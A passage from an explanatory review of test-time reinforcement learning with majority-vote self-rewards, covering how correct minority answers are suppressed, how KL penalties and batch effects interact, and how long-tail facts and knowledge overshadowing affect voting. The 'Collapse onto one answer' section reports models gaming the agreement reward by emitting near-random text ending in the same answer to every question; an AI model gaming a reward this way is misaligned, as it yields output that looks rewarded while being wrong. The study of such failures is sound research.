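Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such losses during ordinary TTRL. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on four sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. They did not penalize the models for moving away from their original versions.

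For each problem, they tracked the share of samples with the right answer. They averaged this share over the first three checkpoints for a starting value and over the last five for a final value, then sorted the problems into six classes.

| Class | Starting share right | Final share right |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | At least 0.70 | At least 0.60 |
| Degraded | At least 0.50 | More than 0.20 below the start |
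| Learned | Below 0.15 | At least 0.50 |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 to 0.70 | More than 0.15 below the start |
| Marginal stable | 0.15 to 0.70 | At most 0.15 below the start, or higher |
| Always wrong | Below 0.15 | Below 0.50 |

On MATH-500, more problems degraded than counted as learned for all three models, while average single-sample accuracy rose for all three.

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
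|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

The Llama model had 269 degraded problems and one learned problem, while Qwen3-4B had four degraded and two learned. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' existing ability: 74.4% of the problems were in the stable class for Qwen3-4B, so the vote mostly reinforced right answers.

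The other benchmarks show smaller losses. On AMC, 12.0% of problems degraded for the Llama model and 1.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. On AIME 2024, one of the 30 problems degraded for the Llama model and one was learned. Nearly all of AIME 2025 was too hard for the Llama model from the start, so few problems could degrade. Losses were greatest where a model could solve many of the problems but not reliably.

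The researchers also tracked the votes on problems that ended up degraded or always wrong. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the right answer at first won the vote in about 58% of training steps on these problems, but it almost never won in the last third of training. Right answers made up 41.1% of samples while the winning answers were still changing often, and 3.3% once changes became rare. Lin and colleagues call the early period the "correct-answer extinction window" and designed a remedy, TTRL-Guard, to act during it. Problems that entered the degraded class rarely returned to the stable one.

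A problem can count as degraded even if the right answer still wins the vote, as when the share of correct samples falls from 0.80 to 0.55. Most of the Llama model's losses were probably larger than this 0.25 drop, since the average drop among its degraded problems on MATH-500 was 0.63.

Comparing degraded with learned problems also makes the harm look larger relative to the benefit than it is, because the criterion for "learned" is much stricter. A rise from 0.20 to 0.90 counts only as "marginally stable", and gains during the first few checkpoints raise the starting value instead of counting as learning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 36 percentage points, yet only 0.4% of its problems qualified as learned.

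The Llama result's reported final accuracy of 52.1% also conflicts with its problem classes. Only 2.8% of its MATH-500 problems were in the stable class. Its degraded problems fell by 0.63 on average, so at most 37% of their samples could have been correct at the end, and its always-wrong problems were below 50% by definition. Even on the most generous assumptions, the classes allow a final accuracy of only about 45%. The reported figure may come from an earlier checkpoint or from samples drawn differently. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the claim that more than half the problems degraded while accuracy rose calls for caution. In the Qwen2.5-7B result, which has no such obvious conflict, 69 problems degraded while average accuracy rose.

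The degraded problems also don't fit the simple flow. At least half of their samples were right at the start, so on average the right answer was already leading and should have gained under the flow. Something else must have reduced its share of the votes, such as noise when the vote was close or updates from other problems. The 53.8% figure is therefore evidence that self-rewarded training can destroy correct answers, but it is not a count of correct minority answers that the vote suppressed. Some of those would be in the two marginal classes or among the always-wrong problems, where the right answer may have appeared in a few samples before disappearing.

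### Collapse onto one answer

Longer training can end in a much broader failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. The model's peak score was about twice its score before training. For two of the collections, its peak accuracy roughly matched that of a model trained with gold rewards.

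On the third and hardest collection, DAPO, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with gold rewards on the same problems kept improving the model. The majority-vote reward rose suddenly as accuracy collapsed. The model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A similar collapse occurred on an easier collection after more than two passes through the data.

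A model gets the highest possible reward by giving every question the same answer, because all its samples then agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. The flow for a single question does not predict this collapse, because the shared answer would rarely have been the most common one for most questions. It can spread only because the model uses the same parameters for all questions. Such a collapse removes correct answers even on questions where they had been winning the vote.

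Shafayat and colleagues saw no such drop in accuracy when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, after which the reward provided almost no further signal. They suggest that a large supply of new questions keeps pushing the model towards agreement, whereas a small set soon stops doing so. Accuracy on a small set can therefore stay stable even when the model loses nearly all its minority answers.

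Repeated voting appears to be part of the cause on large collections. When Shafayat and colleagues took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels throughout, training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Fixed labels can still be wrong, but they cannot drift towards the answers the model produces most often as it changes.

He and colleagues found the same pattern of early gains and later decline with a smaller model and five kinds of self-reward, of which majority voting was among the slowest to deteriorate. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the strength of a penalty for changing the model, and nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

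### What a fixed starting point changes

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, usually based on KL divergence, that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model. If the reference is always the original model, the penalty can in theory stop a correct minority answer from disappearing.

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, derived this result for a model that trains on one question in isolation. They assume that each round of training finds the best possible balance between the majority-vote reward and the penalty. This balance multiplies the leading answer's original probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the leading answer is wrong and starts at $p_0(m)$, the right answer moves from $p_0(a)$ to

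$$\frac{p_0(a)}{1 + p_0(m)\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)}$$

If the wrong answer starts with probability 0.45 and the right one with 0.35, then with $\beta = 1$ the right answer falls to 0.197. It doesn't vanish with another round but stays at 0.197, because that round starts again from the original probabilities and rewards the same leading answer.

The protection disappears if the reference moves with the model. He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability then approaches 1, provided that the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update increases its probability. Kaya and colleagues also state that their bound applies to rewards without GRPO's scaling. As agreement grows, this scaling enlarges the difference between the rewards, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker. If every round reaches its best balance, the formulas give the following probabilities for the right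 answer in the same example.

| Round | Fixed reference, no scaling | Moving reference, no scaling | Fixed reference, GRPO's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

Each round of real training moves only part of the way to this balance, so the table shows the direction of change but not its speed.

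The bound also depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no scaling, the right answer in the example would fall to 0.00004, too rare to appear in most training runs. Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 in the run that collapsed, and Lin and colleagues used no penalty, so neither experiment tests a strong one.

A strong penalty would not correct the error either. In Kaya and colleagues' analysis, the wrong answer remains the most likely one as long as it keeps winning the vote. If it starts with a probability of at least 0.75 and each round uses 32 samples, it has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most likely for ten rounds. The analysis covers a model that starts afresh for each question, so it leaves out any help or harm from other questions.

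Another weakness is that GRPO penalizes changes token by token, and a final answer is usually only a few tokens long. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that changing the final answer while leaving most of the reasoning as it was therefore increases agreement with the smallest penalty. A model could then keep writing varied reasoning while almost always ending on the same answer, so a small average penalty would not show that the correct minority answers had survived.

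## The case that wrong votes mostly cancel out

The equations that predict lock-in describe one question at a time. Wilson and colleagues accept that a vote on one question can't add information about which answer is right. But they argue for studying the batch as a whole, because all its questions change the same parameters. On this view, a wrong vote matters only if many other wrong votes push the model in the same direction. In their measurements on mathematics problems, this hardly happened.

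### Gains that sharpening cannot explain

TTRL provides the best-known evidence for this view. In their main comparison, Zuo and colleagues applied it to six models, and each model's average score over four benchmarks rose by 8 to 24 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most, with its single-sample accuracy rising from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Training on one benchmark also raised this model's scores on the others, although the training used no votes on their questions.

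Before training, this model's maj@64 on MATH-500 was 66.4%. If training had only taught it to give its original most common answers more reliably, maj@64 would have stayed the same. Instead, it rose to 85.2%, which means the right answer was the most common one on 94 more of the 500 questions than before.

Some of the gain probably came from finishing within the token limit and stating an answer in the expected form, rather than from new mathematical ability. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. Similarly, a third of the responses from Wilson and colleagues' main model at first contained no answer that their program could extract, and eight steps of training with gold rewards halved that share. Such habits help with almost every question, so a model can learn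 them from votes on some questions and apply them to the rest, unlike an isolated fact such as the year a bridge opened.

### One question in a large batch

Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question's own update. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step based on a question's own samples changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as a step based on another question did. In a large batch, most of the change therefore comes from the other questions. The figures below give the question's own share.

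| Questions in the batch | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.81% | 3.36% | 29.74% |
| 16 | 3.37% | 0.86% | 25.69% |
| 64 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 0.83% |
| 128 | 0.13% | 0.09% | not measured |

Training on the other questions in a batch can also help where the vote is wrong. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong leading answer and at least one correct sample. By a first-order estimate, the batch update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Almost all of the help came from other questions, and it was as large as it would have been with gold rewards on every question.

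A wrong vote can still give many samples the right reward. When Zuo and colleagues began training on AIME 2024, 92% of individual samples got the reward a gold answer would have given, although most of the votes were wrong. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the samples. Most of the rest were wrong and correctly got 0. The 92% is a poor measure of how voting treats correct minority answers, because they are so rare that mistakes about them barely affect the average. In the bridge example, where the samples are concentrated on two years, only four of the 16 get the right reward.

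### Random arrows and aligned arrows

We can picture an update as an arrow. Its direction represents the mix of parameter changes, and its length represents their size. If 256 arrows of length 1 all point the same way, they add up to an arrow of length 256. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total has a length of about 16, the square root of 256. With 100 times as many arrows, the aligned total is 100 times as long, but the random total is only about 10 times as long.

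Updates from gold rewards are mostly specific to their question, but they share a small component. In Qwen3-4B-Base, this component accounts for about 2.6% of an update's squared length, so an update of length 1 has a shared component of length about 0.16. Over 256 questions, the shared components add up to a length of about 41, while the remaining components largely cancel and add up to about 16. The shared total becomes larger than the rest at a batch size of about 37.

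Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, meaning the fraction of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. With plain gradient steps it acts like a smaller step size, and the optimizers in common use largely compensate for it. The part $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, and only this part turns the update away from the gold direction. Its size relative to the gold update, $R_\perp$, follows from the rule for adding arrows:

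$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with a wrong vote. The typical lengths of the error arrows and the gold arrows are $s_e$ and $s_g$, while $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how much the arrows of each kind point in a common direction.

Suppose the vote is wrong on 40% of questions, the two kinds of arrow are equally long, and the errors share no direction ($\rho_e = 0$). With $\rho_g$ at 0.026, the misdirection is about 23% of the gold update's length for a batch of 256 questions and about 8% for 2,560. It keeps shrinking as the batch grows, whatever the share of wrong votes. But if the errors share as much direction as the gold updates do, the misdirection levels off at 40%.

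Random mistakes in a gold reward are the simplest case. If each reward of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value is $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves the expected update equal to the gold update scaled by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% as long as the gold update but points the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty answer-checkers, gives the more general factor as 1 minus the rate at which wrong answers pass minus the rate at which right answers fail.

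### Do the errors share a direction?

Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that different rewards would produce from the same samples. They used five untrained starting models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, three from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. For every response, they stored a compressed version of its gradient, the parameter change that would make the response more likely. Each reward then corresponds to a different weighting of these gradients.

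Two updates can differ merely because they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into random halves and compared updates across the halves. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two gold updates agreed only to between 0.37 and 0.84. Let $Y$ be this figure, $Z$ the agreement between two majority-vote updates, and $X$ the agreement between a majority-vote update and a gold one. The ratio

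$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

estimates how well the two rewards would agree with unlimited questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, $X$ was 0.834, $Y$ 0.842 and $Z$ 0.831, which gives a ratio very close to 1. Across the five models, the estimates ran from 0.997 to 1.013. The errors of the vote had no more direction in common than updates from a purely random reward.

The researchers then corrupted gold rewards on purpose. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In the other they flipped about the same share by a rule that applied to every question, choosing the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones. The results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base show how much the pattern of errors matters:

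| Reward | Samples with the wrong reward | Agreement with gold direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, 10% flipped at random | 9.8% | 1.00 |
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold, 30% flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Gold, 10% flipped by the length rule | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold, 30% flipped by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
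| Vote of one random sample | 18.9% | 0.96 |

Values above 1 are sampling error. With 30% of rewards flipped by the length rule, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction, so further training would have made right answers less likely on balance.

In the last row, one sample is chosen at random and every sample that matches it is rewarded, so each answer's average reward equals its share of the samples. That share is the agreement reward in the variant that counts the sample itself. This reward favours frequent answers on every question, including those where the vote is right, so the preference pushes in a direction shared across questions. On a single question, a strong runner-up does better under the agreement reward than under a plain majority vote, but over a whole batch the majority vote follows the gold reward slightly more closely.

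The comparisons leave out questions on which the samples were all right or all wrong, since the gold reward gives no signal there, although the vote can still reinforce an error. Questions about obscure facts that the model rarely or never gets right would fall mostly into this group. When Wilson and colleagues put the left-out questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated agreement stayed near 1 (0.985), but the misdirection in a batch of 256 rose from 43% to 75% of the gold update's length.

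Research on faulty answer-checkers mostly supports the distinction between random and shared errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites experiments in which random flips at rates of up to 15% did little damage, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds that noisy rewards mainly slow learning down if they still carry some information. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic errors may delay training, make it level off early or cause it to collapse, depending more on the type of error than on how often it occurs.

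Zhu and Kang (2026) give less favourable evidence in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They argue that earlier reports of successful training on entirely wrong labels used data that still contained correct ones. When the labels really were wrong, accuracy on mathematics ended 8–10% lower than with clean data. This is consistent with the arrow picture, since shrinkage can remove nearly all of the gold update even when nothing misdirects it. But they also found losses of 5–12% from ordinary human labelling errors in a task that turns questions into database queries. Such errors share no obvious direction, so this result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the error rate hardly matters.

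### Where the two training runs ended

Two training runs that start in matching directions can still end with different results, so Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with the majority-vote reward and once with gold rewards. They tested both versions on MATH-500, almost none of which appeared in the training questions.

The untrained model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). Drawing new samples without training would have corrected about 7%. Of the 68 problems where the most common answer was right before training, three (4.4%) had a wrong one afterward, fewer than expected from resampling alone. The model had not trained on any of these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

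Gold rewards still did better than the majority vote. On the whole of MATH-500, the majority vote raised maj@64 from 0.747 to 0.772, a net gain of about 13 questions with a correct leading answer. Gold rewards raised it to 0.845, a net gain of about 49. The gap in single-sample accuracy was much smaller, with gains of 24 points for the majority vote and 26 for gold. The majority vote therefore achieved about nine tenths of gold's improvement in single-sample accuracy but only about a quarter of its improvement in maj@64, which matters more for correct minority answers.

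Misdirection within each batch doesn't seem to explain the gap, since doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close it. Small errors may instead add up over time. Across nine training steps, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold updates and almost zero for a random reward, so they accumulated slightly faster than random vectors would. The majority-vote run also put growing weight on wrong answers, as the difference between its average reward and its true accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the gold run it hardly changed.

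Wilson and colleagues also caution that they trained only one model, for only 26 steps, and that it belongs to the Qwen family, whose models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. They expect self-rewards to fail when the same misconception affects many questions, or when training repeats the same questions until errors build up.

### Why other studies found lasting damage

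An experiment by He and colleagues shows that a model's test scores can improve in the same training run that entrenches some of its errors. They chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, the vote was still wrong on all 32, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen.

Much of the disagreement comes from how often training repeats a question. Wilson and colleagues' run used at most 6,656 of its 29,000 training problems, so it didn't have to repeat any. Zuo and colleagues went through MATH-500 10 times, AMC 30 times and AIME 2024 80 times. If the same wrong answer wins the vote on all 80 passes, the 80 pushes point in roughly the same direction and add up to about 80 times one push, whereas 80 unrelated pushes would add up to only about nine times one push. A question's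 0.1% share of one step can therefore build up to an important effect on that question over a long run. The single-question experiments by Hwang and colleagues and by He and colleagues are the extreme case, because the question's share is 100% and no other questions can help.

Fresh questions alone don't prevent damage, however. He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. This is compatible with the idea that repetition does damage, because the two kinds of damage differ. Repetition can entrench a wrong answer to one question while leaving the rest of the model largely alone. Collapse changes behaviour across all questions. Shafayat and colleagues, for example, saw their model start giving the same final answer to everything. That habit is a shared error in Wilson and colleagues'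 sense, so by their criterion it should do harm once it appears. Their measurements can't show when errors begin to align, because they end long before the 400 to 600 steps at which Shafayat and colleagues' run began to fail.

The strength of the model matters too. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports how several models did after TTRL on the 1,351 mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro:

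| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |

The models that started above 55% gained and the others lost. But low accuracy alone cannot be the cause, because the weakest model improved from 22.0% to 33.6% on AMC. The difference may be due to answer format. AMC answers are numbers, so wrong ones can scatter widely, whereas MMLU-Pro offers at most ten options. A model that drifts towards choosing the same letter on every question would end near 10% accuracy, about where the weakest model finished. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Training length also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised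 in mathematics remained stable under prolonged majority-vote training.

Wilson and colleagues found that the majority-vote update for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially agreed with the gold direction (0.997, give or take about 0.08). Lin and colleagues found their largest share of degraded problems in the same model. The findings are compatible, because Lin and colleagues used different problems and trained on them repeatedly. But initial agreement with the gold direction evidently doesn't guarantee that further training won't make individual answers worse.

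### What divides the two views

Both sides can agree that a wrong vote pushes a correct minority answer down and that other questions may push it back up. Which effect is larger for long-tail facts depends partly on whether a model tends to make the same kind of error about them. The measurements so far cover only mathematics, where a wrong answer is often a mistake specific to one problem. Errors about obscure facts could be just as specific, or they could follow a common rule. For instance, a model that doesn't know where somebody was born might tend to name the country's largest city. Votes on many such questions would then reinforce that habit, much as happened with the length rule. Opinions may be at even greater risk, because a model's political leaning would probably affect its answers to many questions in the same way.

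Cancellation also protects facts better than it restores them. Wilson and colleagues note that GRPO improves only behaviour that a consistent change to the shared parameters can produce. Practice on other problems can teach a model how to check its algebra, but not what year a particular bridge opened. If the model most often gives a wrong year, cancellation can at best leave the right year about as likely as it was before.

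None of this matters when the model's most frequent answer is right, because majority voting then gives the same rewards as the gold answer. The size of the danger therefore depends on how often the most frequent answer is right for questions about obscure subjects.

The views also differ on whether a suppressed answer is gone or hidden. Lin and colleagues call the loss irreversible. Most degraded problems didn't recover under more of the same training, but that doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after majority-vote training on mathematics had collapsed. Their mathematics scores fell sharply, but their scores on programming and on the general questions of MMLU-Pro stayed about the same, and their written reasoning remained largely orderly. This suggests that the collapse changed the final answers more than the abilities behind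 them, although it doesn't show whether any particular suppressed answer survived. If one did, rewording the question or training the model a little on correct answers might bring it back.

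## Whether the right answer to a rare question is the most frequent one

Studies of long-tail knowledge usually measure how often a model gets facts about obscure subjects right before any self-rewarded training. They don't measure how the wrong answers are distributed, which affects the vote just as much.

### How researchers measure recall of rare facts

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity is the number of documents in the training text that mention both its subject and the answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used this measure in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) and found that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports that models often need disproportionately more data to learn a rare fact than a common one. It also notes that researchers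 have no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, which can include local law, rare diseases, regional history and anything written in a little-used language.

Companies seldom publish their training text, so most studies need a substitute for counting documents. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) used the popularity of each question's subject and found lower accuracy for less popular subjects. Its test, PopQA, has 14,267 questions, which *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) divides into four popularity groups to see which facts a new training method helps with. Popularity is often measured by Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to what a model has read. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared page views with signs of familiarity inside 22 models and found an average rank correlation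 of 0.70.

*PhantomBench* (2026) notes that it is well established that models make up more answers about rarer subjects. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the right answer is the most frequent one. When a model is right 30% of the time, the right answer may be its most frequent answer, or a wrong answer may be much more frequent.

### Stored but hard to recall

Researchers usually took the early results to mean that models had never stored the rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting eight answers to each question. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article text leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers were right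 on at least one of these tasks.

The recall test was harder, and the model took it without the article. For each fact, the model had to answer four questions, with two wordings in each of two directions, and get each one right more than half the time. The two directions might be "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" and "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet without writing out any reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. The gap between obscure and popular subjects was mostly a gap in recall, as the results for Gemini-3-Pro show:

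| | Least viewed fifth of pages | Most viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

An answer that makes up more than half the samples must be the most frequent one, so these figures give a rough minimum for how often the right answer is the most frequent. Multiplying the rows puts that minimum at about 60% of the rare facts without reasoning and 79% with it. The true share is probably higher, because the recall test is much stricter than a vote. If three of eight answers are right and the other five all differ, the right answer wins the vote but the fact fails the test. A fact also fails if the model does badly on only one of the four questions.

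For a strong model that reasons before answering, a majority-vote reward would thus mostly reinforce rare facts of this kind. This result has two limits. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, so even its least viewed pages are less obscure than much of what people might ask about. Most experiments with self-rewards also use models far smaller than Gemini-3-Pro. In the Gemma3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had not stored 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model still lacked 23%. If a model never stored a fact, majority voting can only reinforce its most common guess.

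Written reasoning helped mainly with facts the models had already stored. In models built to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. It also made these models' correct answers more consistent across samples, which should help a right answer win the vote. This matters because TTRL usually trains on answers that follow a chain of reasoning, whereas the lock-in experiments by Hwang and colleagues used single-letter answers.

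Whether the right answer is the most frequent one can also depend on the direction of the question. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article and 74% when it ran in reverse. The right answer could therefore be the most frequent in one direction but not the other, and voting would then reward it in the first case and a wrong answer in the second. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, where the model only has to recognise the answer.

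### Why rarity alone does not settle the matter

Suppose two models each answer a question about an obscure subject 100 times. The first is right 12 times, and its 88 errors are spread over 40 different answers, about two samples each. The second is right 30 times, but 45 of its samples give the same wrong answer, such as a better-known composer from the same town. Under GRPO, the rewards for each correct sample are as follows.

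| | Scattered errors | Famous rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct samples | 12 | 30 |
| Samples with the most common wrong answer | a few | 45 |
| Advantage of a correct sample, majority-vote reward | +2.71 | −0.90 |
| Advantage of a correct sample, gold reward | +2.71 | +1.53 |

The majority-vote reward helps the model that is right 12% of the time exactly as much as a gold reward would, but it pushes the model that is right 30% of the time away from the right answer. Accuracy on rare facts can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will lose them, because the more accurate model can be the one that does. The agreement reward would at first barely change how often the second model gives the right answer, because that answer's 30% share is close to the average reward.

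Even when errors are scattered, the right answer wins less often if the vote is small. If a model gives the right answer 12% of the time and each of 40 wrong answers 2.2% of the time, the right answer leads outright in more than four out of five draws of 64 samples, the number that TTRL uses. With 16 samples, it leads in only about three out of ten draws. In the others, a wrong answer ties or beats it by chance, but which one varies from draw to draw, so no single error gains steadily.

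*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes both patterns with one mathematical model, mainly for votes among different language models. The right answer stays in the lead when wrong answers are scattered, but a wrong answer can win the majority when many votes converge on it. In the paper's experiments, a panel of repeated samples from one model could be less accurate than a panel of samples from several models of similar ability, because one model tends to repeat its own errors.

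When a fact is rare, a wrong answer may compete with the right one for the most votes. During training on text, a model that doesn't know a rare detail can often reduce its prediction error by guessing something common. Badhe and colleagues give the example of predicting that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. A model that guesses like this would give the same default answer repeatedly. Sampling methods can add to the problem, because many systems discard the least likely tokens before each random draw. If the first token of a rare right answer is among them, that answer never gets a vote.

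### Names that displace other names

The best evidence for the famous-rival pattern comes from research on knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares part of its wording. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) found this effect in every task and model it tested, and the effect grew stronger as the common fact became more dominant in the training examples.

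Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured this growth by training models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements came in pairs of patterns with a shared part, much as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" share a word. The more common pattern appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the rarer one. The researchers then counted how often a prompt for the rarer pattern produced the common pattern's ending, and divided this rate by the rate at which the models recalled the common pattern correctly. The result, $R$, followed

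$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where $P$ is the ratio between the two frequencies and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio thus adds the same amount to the error rate. What counts is the rarer fact's frequency relative to its rival, so a fairly common fact can lose to a very common one, while a rare fact with no close rival may be safe. Larger models made more of these errors, not fewer. The same law predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on more natural sentences, with an average relative error of 8%.

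Models make similar mistakes in ordinary use. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper about scaling laws to Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on the subject. These are single examples, and the artificial data was built to produce conflicts, so neither shows how often a rare fact competes with a much more common one.

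Zhang and colleagues also tried a form of voting in which the model picks the most consistent of its own samples. On their artificial overshadowing test, this reduced the accuracy of a Llama model from 20.8% to 16.4% and that of a Mistral model from 21.6% to 20.8%. It raised accuracy on some of their other tests, including one on translating proverbs with misleading endings. All of these tests set a dominant wrong answer against the right one, so voting doesn't always reduce accuracy when a wrong answer is dominant.

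Abdallah and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether an answer's fame makes models more likely to choose it. They kept each question and its right answer fixed and changed only the three wrong options, which were random in one version and all more popular than the right answer in another. The table gives accuracy on 874 questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options |
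|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% |

The four smaller models did about as well or better with famous wrong options, possibly because a world-famous name unrelated to the question is easy to rule out. The three stronger models lost between 5.6 and 7.4 points. In another version, with one very famous wrong option and two moderately popular ones, the four smaller models lost between 3 and 6 points. Models therefore seem somewhat more likely to choose a wrong option if it is famous, but not reliably, and its relevance to the question probably matters more.

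The paper's more striking figures are weaker evidence. Five models were given answer options for questions they had answered correctly without them, and 99.8% of their errors were choices of a more popular name. But every wrong option in that version was more popular than the right answer, so almost any error would add to that figure. The paper also reports that 29% of errors with famous wrong options came on questions that the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. The four smaller models in the table had nearly the same overall accuracy in those two versions, so they must have answered about as many questions correctly with famous wrong options but incorrectly with obscure ones.

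### When a model repeats the same mistake

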